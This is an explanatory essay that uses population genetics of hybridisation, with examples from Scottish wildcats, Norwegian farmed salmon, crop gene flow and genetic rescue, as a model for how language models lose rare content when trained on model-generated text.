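# Genetic pollution by hybridisation as a model for AI training data contaminated with model-generated text

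## Gene pools, text corpora and what is being compared

Genetic pollution is the unwanted flow of genes from a domestic, introduced or dominant population into a native one. It happens through hybridisation, the interbreeding of previously separate populations, as when escaped farmed salmon breed with wild salmon or house cats breed with wildcats. Population genetics, the study of how gene frequencies change between generations, describes the effects mathematically.

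Since about 2023, machine learning researchers have worried about a process that looks similar. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, and a growing part of that text comes from other language models. Whether the genetics of hybridisation predicts what models lose by learning from such text depends partly on what counts as a "population" of text. People who use the analogy define that population in different ways.

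### Alleles, drift and gene flow

A gene can exist in several forms, called alleles. A population's gene pool is all the gene copies its members carry, and an allele's frequency is its share of the copies of its gene. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a pond with 100 newts holds 200 copies of each gene. If 30 of the copies of one gene are allele A, the frequency of A is 0.15.

Genetic drift is the random change in allele frequencies that occurs even when no allele is better than another. Each generation inherits a finite sample of the previous generation's gene copies, so by chance some alleles become more common and others become rarer or disappear. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026), which applies population genetics to AI models, compares drift to the way rare surnames vanish from small villages even though the families who bear them are at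 no disadvantage.

The Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of drift, treats each generation as a random draw, with replacement, from the one before, so one copy can be drawn twice and another not at all. An allele with a single copy among 200 has a chance of (1 − 1/200)^200, about 37 per cent, of being lost in the next generation. With ten copies, the chance is about 1 in 28,500. Drift therefore removes rare alleles long before common ones.

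Geneticists measure the variety within a population by its heterozygosity, H, the chance that two gene copies picked at random differ. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared allele frequencies, so H is 0.5 for two alleles at 50 per cent each, 0.18 for two at 90 and 10 per cent, and 0 for a single allele. Under drift alone, a population of N animals with two gene copies each loses on average a fraction 1/(2N) of its heterozygosity per generation. From this, *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives a halving time of 2N log 2 generations, which is about 69 generations for fifty animals and about 1.4 million for a million animals. Real populations usually lose variety faster than an idealised population of the same size, because some members leave many offspring and others none. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised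 population that would lose variety by drift as fast as the real one does.

Gene flow is the movement of alleles from one population into another. The migration rate, m, is the fraction of a population's gene pool that outside genes replace each generation. If 20 of the 200 copies in the newt pond arrived with newts from elsewhere, m is 0.1. Introgression occurs when hybrids keep breeding with the native population and some of the incoming alleles stay permanently. If those alleles go on to replace the native ones, the result is genetic swamping.

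The last quantity, F_ST, measures the difference between populations as the share of total genetic variety that lies between them rather than within them. It is the heterozygosity of all the populations pooled, minus the average heterozygosity inside each, all divided by the pooled figure. When every newt in an eastern pond carries allele A and every newt in a western pond of the same size carries allele B, H inside each pond is 0, the pooled H is 0.5, and F_ST is 1. If the ponds then swap a tenth of their gene pools, A falls to 0.9 in the east and rises to 0.1 in the west, H inside each pond climbs to 0.18, and F_ST drops to 0.64. If the swapping continues until both ponds are half A and half B, H inside each reaches 0.5 and F_ST reaches 0, although no allele has disappeared.

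Gene exchange can increase variety within each population while erasing the difference between them, and drift in isolated populations does the reverse. "Diversity" can mean either the variety within populations or the difference between them, so a claim that something reduces diversity is hard to assess until one knows which is meant. One-way gene flow from a uniform population can eventually reduce variety within the native population too. The native population gains a new allele at first, but if the flow continues, it ends up with little else.

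### How a language model learns, and how its text returns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Training on a corpus, a large collection of text, adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the tokens that really come next receive higher probability. The resulting probabilities are the model's learned distribution. After "The newt lives in a", a model might give "pond" 0.7, "ditch" 0.2 and "tarn" 0.1. Heterozygosity, the chance that two draws differ, can be calculated for tokens as well as alleles, and here it is 0.46.

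The program produces text by repeatedly drawing a token from the distribution and adding it to the text. If it always takes the likeliest token, it will write "pond" every time, and the H of its output will be 0, even though the model still gives "tarn" a probability of one tenth. A model's output can therefore differ in variety from what the model has learned.

The comparison with genetics rests on a loop in which a model estimates frequencies from a corpus and generates a finite sample from its estimate, and the next model estimates frequencies from that sample. Riis (2026) proves part of this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A later model trained to minimise next-token cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving low probability to the token that came next, recovers the next-token probabilities of the published text if it is flexible enough to represent them, and otherwise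 the closest approximation it can represent. If the published text shifts, the next model shifts too. Riis works out the rest of the loop for n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the last few, and does not claim that transformers, the networks behind current systems, obey the same equations.

Model output gets back into training corpora by accident and by design. The accidental route is through the web, where people publish text that a model wrote or partly wrote, and developers then scrape it for the next corpus. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* described such text on hundreds of websites, including CNET and Gizmodo. Along the way, authors choose one draft and discard the others, ranking algorithms promote some pages over others, and developers remove duplicates. The entry of model-generated text into a training corpus is called contamination,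 a word that machine-learning researchers also use for the unrelated problem of test questions leaking into training data.

Developers deliberately add model-generated text to training data through distillation, in which they train one model on another's outputs so that the first resembles the second. Gilestro cites documented cases in which model-generated material makes up over 98 per cent of the data for alignment, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Nobody in those cases regards the material as unwanted, which weakens the comparison with escaped salmon.

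### A loaded word

The biologist Luigi Boitani used the phrase "genetic pollution" in 1983 to warn about dogs breeding with Italy's wolves. The wolves are still a current example, as the title of Smithsonian Magazine's *Nearly Half of Italy’s Wolves Are Part Dog Now, Thanks to Hybridization* shows. The phrase later became widely known through the dispute over genetically engineered crops. Jeremy Rifkin, an American campaigner against biotechnology, recalled in an interview for PBS's *Harvest of Fear* that his lawyers went to court in 1983 to stop the first release of an engineered organism, a bacterium that prevents frost on food crops. In World Wide Words' *Genetic Pollution*, Michael Quinion credits Rifkin's 1998 book *The Biotech Century* with popularising the phrase, in the sense of engineered genes that spread when modified organisms breed with wild relatives.

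Rifkin compared this danger to petrochemical and nuclear pollution. In the extract published as E Magazine's *The Biotech Century*, he argued that engineered organisms are harder to deal with than chemicals because they reproduce, migrate and are virtually impossible to recall. He also feared that farmers would narrow the gene pool by abandoning traditional varieties for a handful of patented seeds. This second loss could happen without any stray pollen, because farmers changed what they planted. The distinction will matter for text, where a few popular models could crowd out other ways of writing without "breeding" with them.

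Conservation biologists use "genetic pollution" broadly. In *Scientists' warning on genetic pollution*, Theodoropoulos, Stewart and Wielstra (2025) apply it to introgression from an introduced species into a native one wherever human activity brought the two together, whether the introduced species is a newt, a house cat or modified maize. They concede that the term is "arguably loaded" and list alternatives, including "swamping", "infection", "assimilation" and "mixing". They keep "pollution" because it conveys that the problem is serious and that people caused it. Biologists who prefer "mixing" object that "pollution" presupposes either that hybrids are less fit than their parents, which is often untrue, or that a pure gene pool is valuable in itself. Theodoropoulos and colleagues themselves mention genetic rescue, in which conservationists deliberately introduce outside alleles to save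 an inbred population.

Legal scholars have applied the same judgement to text. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, published in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, they ask whether language models are "contaminating our data ecosystem". Perhaps human writing deserves protection for its own sake, but population genetics can't show whether it does, because its equations give frequencies without determining which ones are worth keeping.

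### Inbreeding, photocopies, cannibalism, infection

Other metaphors for the problem imply different ideas of what goes wrong. Louis Rosenberg, a technologist, wrote in VentureBeat in 2023 about "generative inbreeding". Inbreeding is mating between close relatives, so the term implies that too little material comes from outside, whereas pollution implies that too much does. Rosenberg in effect uses both ideas, since he starts from a clean "gene pool" of human work which inbreeding then corrupts. The biology of inbreeding does not transfer well in any case, because inbreeding harms animals chiefly when an individual inherits two copies of a harmful recessive allele, and a language model has no paired copies that could mask such an allele.

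Rosenberg also compares the process to a photocopy of a photocopy. Repeated photocopying has a single line of descent, with no population and no migrants, and errors build up across the whole page. Under drift, by contrast, rare content vanishes while common content survives almost untouched.

Nerlich (2024), in *From contamination to collapse*, traces the cannibal image to the label "Model Autophagy Disorder". Autophagy means self-eating, and the initials MAD allude to mad cow disease, which cattle caught from feed containing the remains of cattle and sheep. The image implies that model text is dangerous because a model produced it, so an accurate, varied page written by a model would be as bad as a dull one. The mathematics of drift does not support this, because only the frequencies matter. Nerlich finds the disease image close to the phrase "model collapse", the usual name for the loss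 of rare content, and finally of quality, when successive generations of models learn from model output.

Infection implies an agent that multiplies inside its host and spreads to others, so a small exposure may be enough. Poison, the word in the Scientific American headline, implies that the dose matters. *Data Pollination*, by Xie, Pei and colleagues, uses its title as a gentler name for the unintentional circulation of model outputs through shared platforms and web corpora. Pollination doesn't imply a native stock that needs defending, and it suggests that the receiving plant may benefit.

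### Two mappings

The genetic analogy itself comes in two versions, which give the same piece of text different roles.

In the corpus mapping, the population is the body of public text, and its alleles are words, phrases and facts. Human writing is the native stock and model writing is the introduced stock. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) contains an early statement of the parallel, with a vocabulary of words in place of alleles. Riis makes the parallel exact for a simple case. In each generation, new text from a model fitted to the current corpus replaces a fraction of that corpus. If the model tracks single-word frequencies and the new text replaces the whole corpus, the process is the Wright-Fisher model.

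Model text counts as introduced, as in hybridisation, only to the extent that models write with different frequencies from people, whether because of their training, their sampling settings or their mistakes. In Riis's neutral case, the generated text has the same frequencies as the corpus, apart from sampling error, so the corpus is in effect reproducing itself and nothing foreign enters it. Drift can still occur in that case, but pollution requires an F_ST above 0 between human and model text.

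In the model mapping, each model is a population, its learned distribution is the gene pool, and text from other models corresponds to migrants. Gilestro works out a simplified version with one lineage, in which knowledge is a set of probabilities over items, each standing for a capability, a fact or a mode of behaviour. A new model learns from n samples of its predecessor's output plus r samples of real data, and its probabilities are the item frequencies in the pooled n + r samples. The samples are the individuals and the real data are the immigrants. Human text here is the outside supply that keeps an isolated lineage from losing its variety, whereas in the corpus mapping it is the native stock at risk.

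Xie and colleagues treat the models themselves as the interacting population. Gilestro does much the same with merging, the averaging of two trained models' weights, by treating the models as parents. These analogies concern how models breed and compete more than how text affects a model.

Suppose a developer trains model A partly on the output of model B. Under the corpus mapping, introduced text has entered A's training data, and the worry is that human forms will make up a smaller share of it. Under the model mapping, A has received migrants. If B's output contains words or facts that A lacked, variety within A increases while the difference between A and B shrinks. Both descriptions can be correct, as they were for the two ponds. Someone who uses only A may find it richer, but there may be less reason to use both models.

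Both mappings borrow their mathematics from the Wright-Fisher model. *Population genetics of identity by descent* (2014) lists the model's assumptions: non-overlapping generations, a constant population size, equal fitness and no internal structure. Text departs from all of them to some degree. Old pages stay online beside new ones, the total amount of text grows, editors and ranking systems favour some writing, and text is divided by language and specialism. Question marks in the table indicate doubtful correspondences.

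| In genetics | Corpus as population | Model as population | Why the entry is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allele | A word, phrase or fact (?) | An item: a fact, capability or mode of behaviour (?) | No agreed unit. Riis counts words; Gilestro concludes that models inherit "conventions", ways of answering a class of questions |
| Individual | A document, or a single token (?) | One training sample | A document holds thousands of words at once and has no pair of parents |
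| Generation | One round of publishing, scraping and retraining (?) | One model that learns from its predecessor's output (?) | Old text remains available, so rounds overlap and developers can return to earlier data |
| Migrant | A model-written text (?) | A text from another model, or from a person | Model text descends from the human text it joins |
| Population size | Tokens or documents generated per round (?) | The n + r training samples (?) | Words in one document are not independent draws, and networks do not copy their samples exactly, so the effective size may be far from the count |

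## What hybridisation does to native variety

The effect of gene flow on a native population depends on how fast outside genes arrive, how much the two populations differ, whether the hybrids thrive, and whether the flow stops. Some of these effects follow from simple arithmetic, but biologists have had to measure others in cats, fish and crops.

### An allele under steady inflow

Suppose that in every generation gene copies from a source population replace a fraction m of the native gene pool, and that the source itself stays the same. Write p for the frequency of some allele among the natives and p_source for its frequency in the source. The next generation's frequency is an average of the two, weighted by m:

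p(next) = (1 − m) p + m p_source

Subtracting p_source from both sides leaves (1 − m)(p − p_source) on the right, so the gap between the native and the source frequency shrinks by the same proportion every generation. Starting from p_0, after t generations,

p(t) = p_source + (p_0 − p_source)(1 − m)^t

If the source lacks the allele, p_source is 0 and the allele's frequency after t generations is p_0(1 − m)^t. At m = 0.05, the frequency falls by a twentieth each generation and halves in about 14 generations. That is roughly 40 years for cats, with a generation of three years, and about 70 years for salmon, with a generation of five.

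The allele's frequency never reaches zero in the formula, but a finite population can lose the allele entirely. In a pond of 100 newts, which carry 200 copies of the gene, an allele that began at a frequency of 0.9 would be down to about one copy after some 100 generations, and drift would soon remove it.

Purebred animals vanish much sooner than native alleles. An animal is purebred only if its family tree contains no incomer, and the number of ancestors doubles with each generation back. If incomers make up 5 per cent of the breeding animals every generation and all animals mate at random, an animal born five generations after the start has 62 ancestors from that period (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32). The chance that all 62 were natives is 0.95^62, or about 4 per cent. Yet 77 per cent of the gene copies in the population are still native. Counting only purebred animals would therefore make the native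 population look almost extinct, although nearly all its alleles are still present.

### Variety within, difference between

The recursion also shows how fast the two newt ponds from the previous section become alike. Suppose allele A starts at a frequency of 0.9 in one pond and 0.1 in the other, and the ponds exchange 5 per cent of their gene pools every generation. The average frequency stays at 0.5, while the gap between the ponds, d, starts at 0.8 and shrinks by a tenth each generation. Heterozygosity inside each pond, H, equals 0.5 − d²/2 and so approaches 0.5, while F_ST equals d² and approaches 0. In ten generations H rises from 0.18 to 0.46 and F_ST falls from 0.64 to 0.08, but samples from a single pond would show only the rise in H.

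One-way flow is harsher, but it begins in the same way. Suppose that the native population has the allele at 0.9, the source lacks it, and m is 0.05:

| Generation | Native allele's frequency | H in the native population | F_ST between natives and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 43 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
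| 100 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Heterozygosity (H) rises for about 11 generations, because the incoming allele is rare at first and each new copy makes the population more mixed. Once the two alleles are equally common, further inflow makes the population more uniform, and H returns to its starting value after about 43 generations. A biologist who measured only H in generation 25 would report twice the original variety, even though nearly three-quarters of the population's genes would by then have come from outside. F_ST falls from the first generation onwards, so it gives an earlier warning, provided that someone has sampled the source.

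### Two kinds of swamping

The arithmetic so far assumes that hybrids survive and reproduce as well as other individuals. When they don't, a native population can disappear without taking in any foreign genes. *Hybridization and extinction* (Todesco, Pascual and colleagues, 2016) calls this demographic swamping. Suppose females of a rare species raise an average of 1.1 fertile daughters each when they mate with their own kind. If a fifth of them mate with a more common relative and produce only sterile young, the average falls to 0.88, and the population shrinks by 12 per cent a generation. It shrinks whenever more than about 9 per cent of matings are with the other species. Strong reproductive barriers of this sort have contributed to the decline of Fowler's toad, which hybridises with the Gulf Coast toad, according to *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation*.

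In genetic swamping, fertile hybrids replace the purebred animals. Todesco and colleagues consider swamping to have occurred once that replacement happens, even though all the native alleles may still survive in the hybrids. If the inflow continues, it removes those alleles too, as the recursion above shows.

Todesco and colleagues searched the literature from 1975 to 2015 for papers on hybridisation and extinction, and two readers scored each paper, which left 143 independent cases. In 69 of these, hybridisation threatened a population or species with extinction, and 87 per cent of those threats came from genetic swamping. Hybridisation posed an extinction threat in 72 per cent of the cases where people had caused or encouraged it, and in 46 per cent of the others. These figures are rough because the search terms favoured alarming cases, and the team concede that none of their comparisons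 would be statistically significant after the strictest correction for the number of tests they ran.

Some hybrids can reproduce but are less fit than their parents, which is called outbreeding depression. This can happen because the hybrid suits neither parent's habitat, or because some alleles from the two populations work badly together, although each works well in its own population. Crossing can also break up combinations of genes that selection has built up to function as a set.

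The damage from hybridisation often appears after the first generation. A first-generation hybrid inherits an intact set of genes from each parent, and its mixed ancestry can mask harmful recessive alleles. Its offspring inherit reshuffled sets. When Suzanne Edmands crossed populations of the small crustacean *Tigriopus californicus*, the first generation did better than its parents, the second did worse, and the third had recovered. Todesco and colleagues describe plant experiments in which selection cleared the damage in five to ten generations. In a computer simulation by Edmands and a co-worker, the damage lasted 375 generations on average. Sally Aitken and Michael Whitlock partly explained this difference with a model in which the immigrants also carry some locally useful alleles. Recovery then takes fewer than ten generations, provided that the immigrants come only once. A small, continuous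 inflow can be as harmful as one large mixing, because it keeps adding badly adapted alleles.

### The Scottish wildcat

In the summer of 2026 the Saving Wildcats project released its fiftieth captive-bred wildcat into the Cairngorms, in the Scottish Highlands. *Wildcat conservationists hail breeding success in Highlands* (Smith, 2026) reports that 44 kittens have been born in the wild so far. Eleven of the released cats have died, five of them in collisions with vehicles, according to *50 wildcats released into Scottish Highlands in major conservation milestone* (Sohail, 2026). The project now plans to release wildcats it has bred with Spanish ones, their closest living relatives, to widen the gene pool.

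The releases come from captive stock because the remaining wild population is a mix of wildcat and domestic cat. Every wild-living cat sampled in Scotland since 2014 has had some domestic ancestry, according to the *Genetic Scorecard Indicator* from NatureScot, the Scottish government's nature agency. How many of them still count as wildcats depends on the threshold used. Senn, Ghazali and colleagues (2018), in *Distinguishing the victim from the threat*, tested 295 cats at 35 places in the genome where wildcats and domestic cats usually differ. They counted a cat as a wildcat if the lower bound of its estimated wildcat ancestry was at least 75 per cent. Of 60 museum specimens, mostly cats that gamekeepers had shot between 1895 and the 1980s, 54 passed. Of 125 cats found dead since about 1990, most of them on roads, 21 passed. A later five-year project collected 529 genetic samples from wild-living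 cats, and the University of Edinburgh reports that none qualified.

*Genetic swamping of the critically endangered Scottish wildcat was recent* (Howard-McCombe, Jamieson and colleagues, 2023) compared whole genomes from modern cats, museum skins and archaeological remains. To date the mixing with domestic cats, it measured unbroken stretches of domestic DNA, which start out as long as a chromosome and get shorter with each generation of breeding. The lengths suggest an average of 8.6 generations of mixing, which puts the onset between the late 1950s and the mid-1990s. The museum specimens fit this date, since none from before 1956 has more than about 5 per cent domestic ancestry. Cats from 1997 to 2018 had between 11 and 74 per cent. The simple recursion gives 37 per cent for a steady inflow of 5 per cent per generation over nine generations, which is within that range, although nobody has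 measured the yearly rate.

Howard-McCombe and colleagues estimate that wildcats' effective population size was lowest around 1950, shortly before hybridisation with domestic cats took off. Domestic cats had by then lived in Britain for more than 2,000 years, but something had kept the two apart until wildcats became scarce. Saving Wildcats, in *Nature Restoration Fund secures a future for Scotland’s wildcats*, infers that wildcats prefer other wildcats as mates when they can find them. On this account, which NatureScot shares, hybridisation is a symptom of a small population at least as much as a cause of its decline.

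Even so, Howard-McCombe and colleagues found all but 0.13 per cent of the wildcat's genome somewhere in their sample, scattered in pieces among hybrids and captive animals. In this population, losing purebred animals has not meant losing most of the native alleles. NatureScot suggests that hybridisation may have preserved a genome that would otherwise have gone extinct with its last few carriers. The captive cats average 18 per cent domestic ancestry. *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information* reports that breeders could bring this close to the level before hybridisation by mapping which stretches of each cat's genome are domestic and choosing mates accordingly.

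Selection may have favoured some domestic genes in the hybrids. In 43 regions of their genomes, domestic ancestry was more common than chance would produce, and one of these regions includes part of the major histocompatibility complex, a cluster of immune genes. No region showed a comparable excess of wildcat ancestry. Howard-McCombe and colleagues propose that domestic cats brought diseases with them, and that hybrids survived because they also inherited the domestic cats' resistance. Neighbouring domestic genes would then have spread along with the useful ones. This is plausible but unproven, because they infer the cause from where the genes lie and have no record of which diseases killed which cats.

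### Farmed salmon in Norwegian rivers

Norway's Institute of Marine Research surveyed 215 rivers in 2025, the most since its monitoring programme began in 2014. The SalmonBusiness article *Norway* reports few escaped farmed salmon in most of them. Troms, in the north, had more, probably because 27,000 fish had escaped from a farm shortly before the wild salmon began entering the rivers.

A year with few escapes does little to undo the accumulated gene flow from farmed salmon. Between 200,000 and 300,000 farmed salmon escape annually in Norway, according to *Identifying escaped farmed salmon from fish scales using deep learning*, and farmed fish outnumber wild ones about a thousand to one. *Genetic Markers for Tracing Introgression of Farmed Atlantic Salmon* (Hagen, Hindar and colleagues, 2025) reports introgression from farmed fish in about two-thirds of the 250 wild populations tested. The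 Norwegian Institute for Nature Research's *New digital portal shows interbreeding between wild and farmed Atlantic salmon* classes more than 30 per cent of the 250 as "poor", meaning that they show large genetic changes. Ireland has a smaller share of affected populations, at 34 per cent in a survey of 133 rivers, according to Oceanographic's *One third of wild Irish Atlantic salmon carry farmed fish genetics* (2026).

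*Three Decades of Farmed Escapees in the Wild* (Glover, Quintela and colleagues, 2012) provides the best test of the arithmetic. It compared DNA from archived fish scales, most of them from the 1970s and 1980s, with DNA from recent fish in 21 Norwegian rivers. The study covered 3,049 salmon and 22 microsatellites, which are short repeated stretches of DNA that vary in length between individuals. Six rivers had clearly changed. In those six, the number of distinct alleles, adjusted for sample size, rose by an average of 15.8, compared with 2.6 in the six most stable rivers. F_ST among the six changed rivers fell from 0.058 to 0.039, while it stayed at about 0.027 among the stable ones. Between two of the rivers, Opo and Vosso, it fell from 0.033 to 0.008.

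Variety within the changed rivers had risen and the differences between them had shrunk, as the equations predict for gene flow. Drift would have reduced variety within rivers and widened the differences between them. Glover and colleagues also simulated drift alone, a thousand times for each of several population sizes, and ruled it out as the main cause. *Atlantic salmon populations invaded by farmed escapees* reports later work with markers that distinguish farmed from wild fish, in which every population that had changed significantly had become more like farmed salmon.

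The number of escapees predicted genetic change poorly. In the Etne, farmed fish made up an average of 57 per cent of the salmon in autumn surveys, yet Glover and colleagues detected no genetic change there. They suspect that dense native populations resist introgression better, perhaps because escapees find fewer places to spawn and fewer mates. The method could also have missed some introgression, because farmed and wild fish share most of their alleles. Norwegian breeders founded their stocks from more than 40 local rivers in the 1970s. Hagen and colleagues estimated F_ST between farmed salmon and the main Norwegian wild group at only 0.014 across the whole genome. Selecting the 250 most informative markers raised it to 0.094.

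A river's salmon can gain alleles without becoming better adapted. After about 14 generations of breeding for commercial traits, farmed salmon survive less well in the wild than native ones, and hybrids fall in between. *Selection against individuals from genetic introgression of escaped farmed salmon* followed young salmon in the River Alta from two hatching years up to the age of two, to see whether farmed ancestry became rarer as the fish grew and the weaker ones died. As the title indicates, selection did work against the introgressed fish. Selection can therefore keep a population's introgression below what the recursion predicts, though young salmon die in the process.

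### When no foreign allele arrives

Variety can also fall without any foreign genes, if a few parents produce too many of the young. Hatcheries often catch some wild fish, breed them in tanks and release the offspring into the same river. Nils Ryman and Linda Laikre calculated the effect on variety in 1991. Let x be the share of the next generation that comes from the captive parents, Nc the effective number of those parents and Nw the effective number of wild ones.

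Two gene copies drawn at random from the young both come from the captive group with probability x², and the chance that they then descend from one and the same parental copy is 1/(2Nc). The corresponding figure for the wild group is (1 − x)² times 1/(2Nw). Added together, these give the chance of shared descent for the whole population, 1/(2Ne), where Ne is its effective size. Multiplying through by two gives

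1/Ne = x²/Nc + (1 − x)²/Nw

If ten captive parents and a thousand wild ones breed, and the hatchery supplies half of the young, then 1/Ne = 0.25/10 + 0.25/1000 = 0.02525, and the effective population size, Ne, is about 40. The river may hold twice as many fish as before, yet it loses variety by drift 25 times as fast as it would with the wild parents alone. If the hatchery supplied one tenth of the young, Ne would be about 550. The captive fish avoid genetic harm only if their share of the young roughly matches their share of the parents, about one per cent here, and at that level the hatchery adds very few fish.

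Unlike such hatcheries, salmon farms took their first fish from many rivers, so at first they introduced new alleles. A source with few ancestors causes both problems at once.

### Crops, and a threshold

In wild plants, selection can preserve a native allele despite gene flow from crops, but it cannot keep the crop gene out entirely. Suppose crop pollen carries a gene that is useful in a field but harmful in the wild, and each copy reduces a wild plant's offspring by a fraction s. If crop genes arrive at rate m, the native allele settles at a frequency of 1 − m/s, which is 0.75 when s = 0.2 and m = 0.05. The native allele disappears only if m reaches s, when crop genes arrive as fast as selection can remove them.

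Haygood, Ives and Andow modelled this situation in *Consequences of recurrent gene flow from crops to wild relatives* (2003). They found that crop genes could take over quite easily even when selection opposed them, and that the takeover could be abrupt. The abruptness depends on how much harm each copy of a crop gene does. Suppose that one copy reduces a plant's offspring by a fifth and a second copy does no further harm. While crop genes are rare, nearly all of them are in hybrids that do worse than the purely wild plants around them, so selection removes them effectively. Once crop genes are common, most native copies are in hybrids that do no better than the crop-like plants around them, so selection barely favours the native copies.

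Solving the equation for this case gives a limit of about 5.6 per cent inflow. At 5 per cent, the native allele is stable at a frequency of 0.63. At 6 per cent, it falls towards zero, slowly at first. If farmers then cut the inflow back to 5 per cent, the allele recovers only from a frequency above 0.31. Below that, it keeps falling unless they cut the inflow much further. An inflow of 1 per cent would let it recover from anything above about 0.04. Biologists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Haygood, Ives and Andow also found that small populations and unfit hybrids make the takeover easier, and that a slight rise in inflow can drastically shrink the wild population at the same time.

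Wild plants have no such barrier against a crop gene that helps them. Theodoropoulos and colleagues note that weedy rice, a close relative that infests rice fields, has acquired herbicide resistance in the southern United States by crossing with cultivated varieties. In 2004, researchers found that wind-borne pollen from an Oregon trial of creeping bentgrass, engineered to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate, had passed the trait to resident wild grasses up to 14 kilometres away. In these cases one allele spreads because it is useful, and the rest of the native genome may barely change.

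### What conservation biologists disagree about

Judith Rhymer and Daniel Simberloff argued in *Extinction by hybridization and introgression* (1996) that hybridisation was cause for alarm, though researchers then had few worked-out examples. In *The problems with hybrids* (2001), Fred Allendorf and colleagues proposed guidelines that separated natural hybridisation, which is part of evolution and needs no remedy, from hybridisation caused by people. For the second kind, they advised protecting the remaining pure populations first. If none remain, the hybrids may be all there is to save. The Scottish wildcat is now in that position. Senn and colleagues explain that strict removal of hybrids would destroy much of the wildcat's own genome, while lenient rules would mean spending money on conserving a hybrid swarm.

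Defenders of deliberate crossing point first to the Florida panther, a puma population that had fallen to about two dozen animals by the early 1990s and showed heart defects and other signs of inbreeding. In 1995 managers released eight female pumas from Texas. Warren Johnson and colleagues reported in 2010 that the population had since tripled, its heterozygosity had doubled and the signs of inbreeding had declined. Scott Creel had objected in 2006 that adding eight breeding animals to so small a population could help it grow whatever genes they carried, so the new genes may not explain all of the recovery. The doubled heterozygosity and the better health of the mixed animals still suggest that the new genes helped.

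According to the recursion, the panther and the wildcat are at different points on the same curve. A single replacement of 20 per cent of the gene pool lowers an allele's frequency from 0.9 to 0.72 and raises heterozygosity from 0.18 to 0.40. If the inflow then stops, the gain lasts, apart from slow losses to drift. Todesco and colleagues include this condition in their definition of genetic rescue, which requires that gene flow be limited in time or amount, or that selection be strong enough to keep the two lineages distinct. Even so, Florida's pumas are now more like those of Texas, which is a loss to anyone who valued the difference for its own sake.

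Richard Frankham pooled earlier studies and found that crossing an inbred population with another raised fitness in 93 per cent of cases. Todesco and colleagues found only one definite and two possible rescues among their 143 cases. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Frankham left out crosses with a high risk of outbreeding depression, while Todesco and colleagues looked for papers that mentioned extinction, and most of their cases involved separate species that were not inbred. Frankham's figure is a fair guide to planned crosses between related populations but a poor guide to unplanned hybridisation, such as when cats stray or fish escape.

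Mathematical models also give different estimates of the risk. In simulations by Diana Wolf and colleagues, hybridisation always ended in extinction unless the two species lived in different habitats and each was at least three times as competitive in its own habitat as in the other's. Alex Buerkle and colleagues found a stable hybrid zone between the two species in 84 per cent of their simulations and extinction in about 14 per cent. Much of the gap comes from the set-up. Wolf's team scattered both species at random and counted any plant with a trace of foreign ancestry as lost. Buerkle's team started with the species in separate clusters and judged membership by a few genes that matter for fertility. A strict definition of purity makes extinction almost inevitable, as the family-tree calculation showed.

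In 2008, Mathias Currat and colleagues challenged the expected direction of gene flow. At the edge of an invasion the invaders are few, so a handful of crosses with natives makes up a large share of their gene pool. If two natives join ten invaders, m for the invaders is one sixth, while the same two crosses have little effect on a thousand natives. The invading group then multiplies, and the native alleles it has picked up multiply with it. On this argument, invaders should end up with many local genes, and competition should threaten the natives more than introgression does. Todesco and colleagues reply that the result requires interbreeding while the invaders are still rare, and released ducks and fish often arrive in large numbers. They also cite a later model with more realistic assumptions, in which genes flowed about equally both ways. Their own survey held too little data to settle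 the matter.

Hybridisation can also supply useful alleles, though an allele that helps one species may harm others. In Brazil, a native moth of the genus *Helicoverpa* has become more resistant to insecticides through an allele from an invasive relative, which is bad for farmers. California's hybrid tiger salamanders stay longer in the larval stage than native ones and eat more of other amphibians' tadpoles. Theodoropoulos and colleagues use such cases to argue that hybrids can change an ecosystem even when no species disappears.

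They warn against the replacement of native alleles, which they treat as extinction at the level of genes, in addition to any loss of species. They agree that removing hybrids can be a mistake when most members of a rare species carry introduced alleles. They mainly object that the problem is neglected. A search of more than 18 million policy documents found 188 that mention genetic pollution in connection with hybrids, and hybrids have no clear legal status in most places. Todesco and colleagues raise a harder question that more data won't answer, which is whether anyone should oppose genetic swamping if the resulting hybrids are more varied and fitter than the population they replaced.

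## The case for the genetic model: rare forms are lost by sampling

Hybridisation requires two populations, but the best-tested part of the genetic analogy needs only one, a line of models each trained on the previous one's output. Researchers who defend this part argue that such a line will lose rare words and facts by chance, even if no foreign text ever reaches it. Their argument rests on the fact that, under simple assumptions, retraining a model on its own output is mathematically identical to the Wright-Fisher model of genetic drift.

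### Sample, refit, repeat

Suppose each new model is trained only on n samples from the previous one, and gives each item a probability equal to its share of those samples. This is the Wright-Fisher process, with n in place of the number of gene copies. Fitting by observed shares is realistic for simple models. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a basic next-token predictor learns exactly these shares, separately for each context.

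The model from the first section continues "The newt lives in a" with "pond" (0.7), "ditch" (0.2) or "tarn" (0.1). If the phrase turns up 20 times in each generation's corpus (n = 20), the expected number of tarns is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so the new model's expected probability for "tarn" is still 0.1. The actual probability varies around 0.1 with variance p(1 − p)/n, where p is the current probability. The standard deviation here is about 0.07, and the next generation starts from the resulting value.

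Heterozygosity, H, does have a direction. Pick two of the 20 samples at random, with replacement. With probability 1/n they are the same sample and cannot differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, and they differ with a probability equal to its H. On average, therefore,

H(next) = (1 − 1/n) H, and after t generations H(t) = (1 − 1/n)^t H(0)

With n = 20, H loses 5 per cent per generation and falls from 0.46 to half that value in about 14 generations.

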